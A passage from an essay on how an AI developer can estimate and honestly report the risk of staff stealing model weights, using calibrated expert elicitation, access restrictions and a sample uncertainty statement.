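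They also tested one of their reviewers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities he was checking, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but three successes are compatible with a reviewer who catches only 37% of such errors. The test shows only that he noticed figures he found implausible, and the original figures could still have been wrong.

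A better check is to ask experts questions whose answers the organisers already know. In Cooke's Classical Model, experts give a median and a 90% range for each of these "seed" questions. With 20 questions, about 18 of the true answers should fall inside an expert's ranges, and an expert whose ranges contain only 10 is badly overconfident. The organisers then give more weight to experts whose ranges are accurate and narrow.

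Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts. A standard statistical test rejected about three-quarters of the experts' stated uncertainties as inaccurate. In 42 of the studies, weighting experts by performance did better than weighting them equally on questions not used to set the weights.

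That test may be too harsh if the seed questions share a cause. For example, five questions about thefts at one company in one year might all have surprising answers because of a single round of layoffs. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, found in simulations that the usual test could reject up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. The developer should therefore draw its questions from different companies, periods and kinds of theft. Even then, the questions can only cover discovered thefts, and an expert who is accurate about those may still be wrong about undiscovered ones.

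Researchers have seldom tested security experts' forecasts directly. In one test, reported in *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks* (2012), Holm, Sommestad and colleagues asked 15 participants in a cyber defence exercise how often a certain type of attack would succeed. A model built from their answers predicted about 80%, but only 56 of 169 attempts in the exercise succeeded, or 33%. The individual estimates ranged from 50% to 99%, so no average of them could have been as low as 33%. However, the experts may have counted repeated tries against one computer as a single attack. On that definition the attackers succeeded every time, because they broke into each type of system at least once. Holm and colleagues could also check only one of their eight scenarios.

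The developer must therefore say what counts as an attempt before asking for an attempt rate. The rate would vary greatly depending on whether an attempt means looking up where the weights are stored, copying a single file or trying to upload the whole model.

The developer should also preserve disagreement when it combines the experts' answers. Cooke and colleagues give the example of one expert whose 90% range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider implausible. Combining their probability distributions instead keeps some probability on both experts' ranges.

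### What the developer may claim

Suppose the developer reduces the number of people with lone access to 25, and tests suggest that colleagues approve 5% of improper requests. If recruiters do not concentrate on those 25 people, the expected number of thefts falls by about 90%. If they concentrate on them as much as in the earlier example, it falls by about 45%. Applying the larger reduction to the bottom of the original range and the smaller one to the top gives a new range of 0.0002 to 0.15 thefts a year.

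Delaney and colleagues ask developers to state the bounds of their uncertainty where they can, because false precision is worse. A statement that does so might read:

> Twenty-five of our staff can copy a complete set of model weights without anyone else's help, down from 500 last year. Independent auditors checked every account, administrator and backup, including those for retired models. Twenty of the other 475 people each tried to copy a dummy model alone, and all failed. Our staff approved five of the 100 improper requests that testers submitted. We estimate that restricting access has cut the expected number of thefts by between 45% and 90%, depending on how far foreign recruiters now concentrate on the 25. We expect between 0.0002 and 0.15 thefts a year. The range is wide because it relies on experts' guesses about how often staff try to steal weights, and our clean record does little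 to narrow it. It does not include thefts by routes we have failed to identify. We will withdraw this statement if anyone outside the 25 manages to copy the weights, or a dummy model of the same size, without a second person's help.
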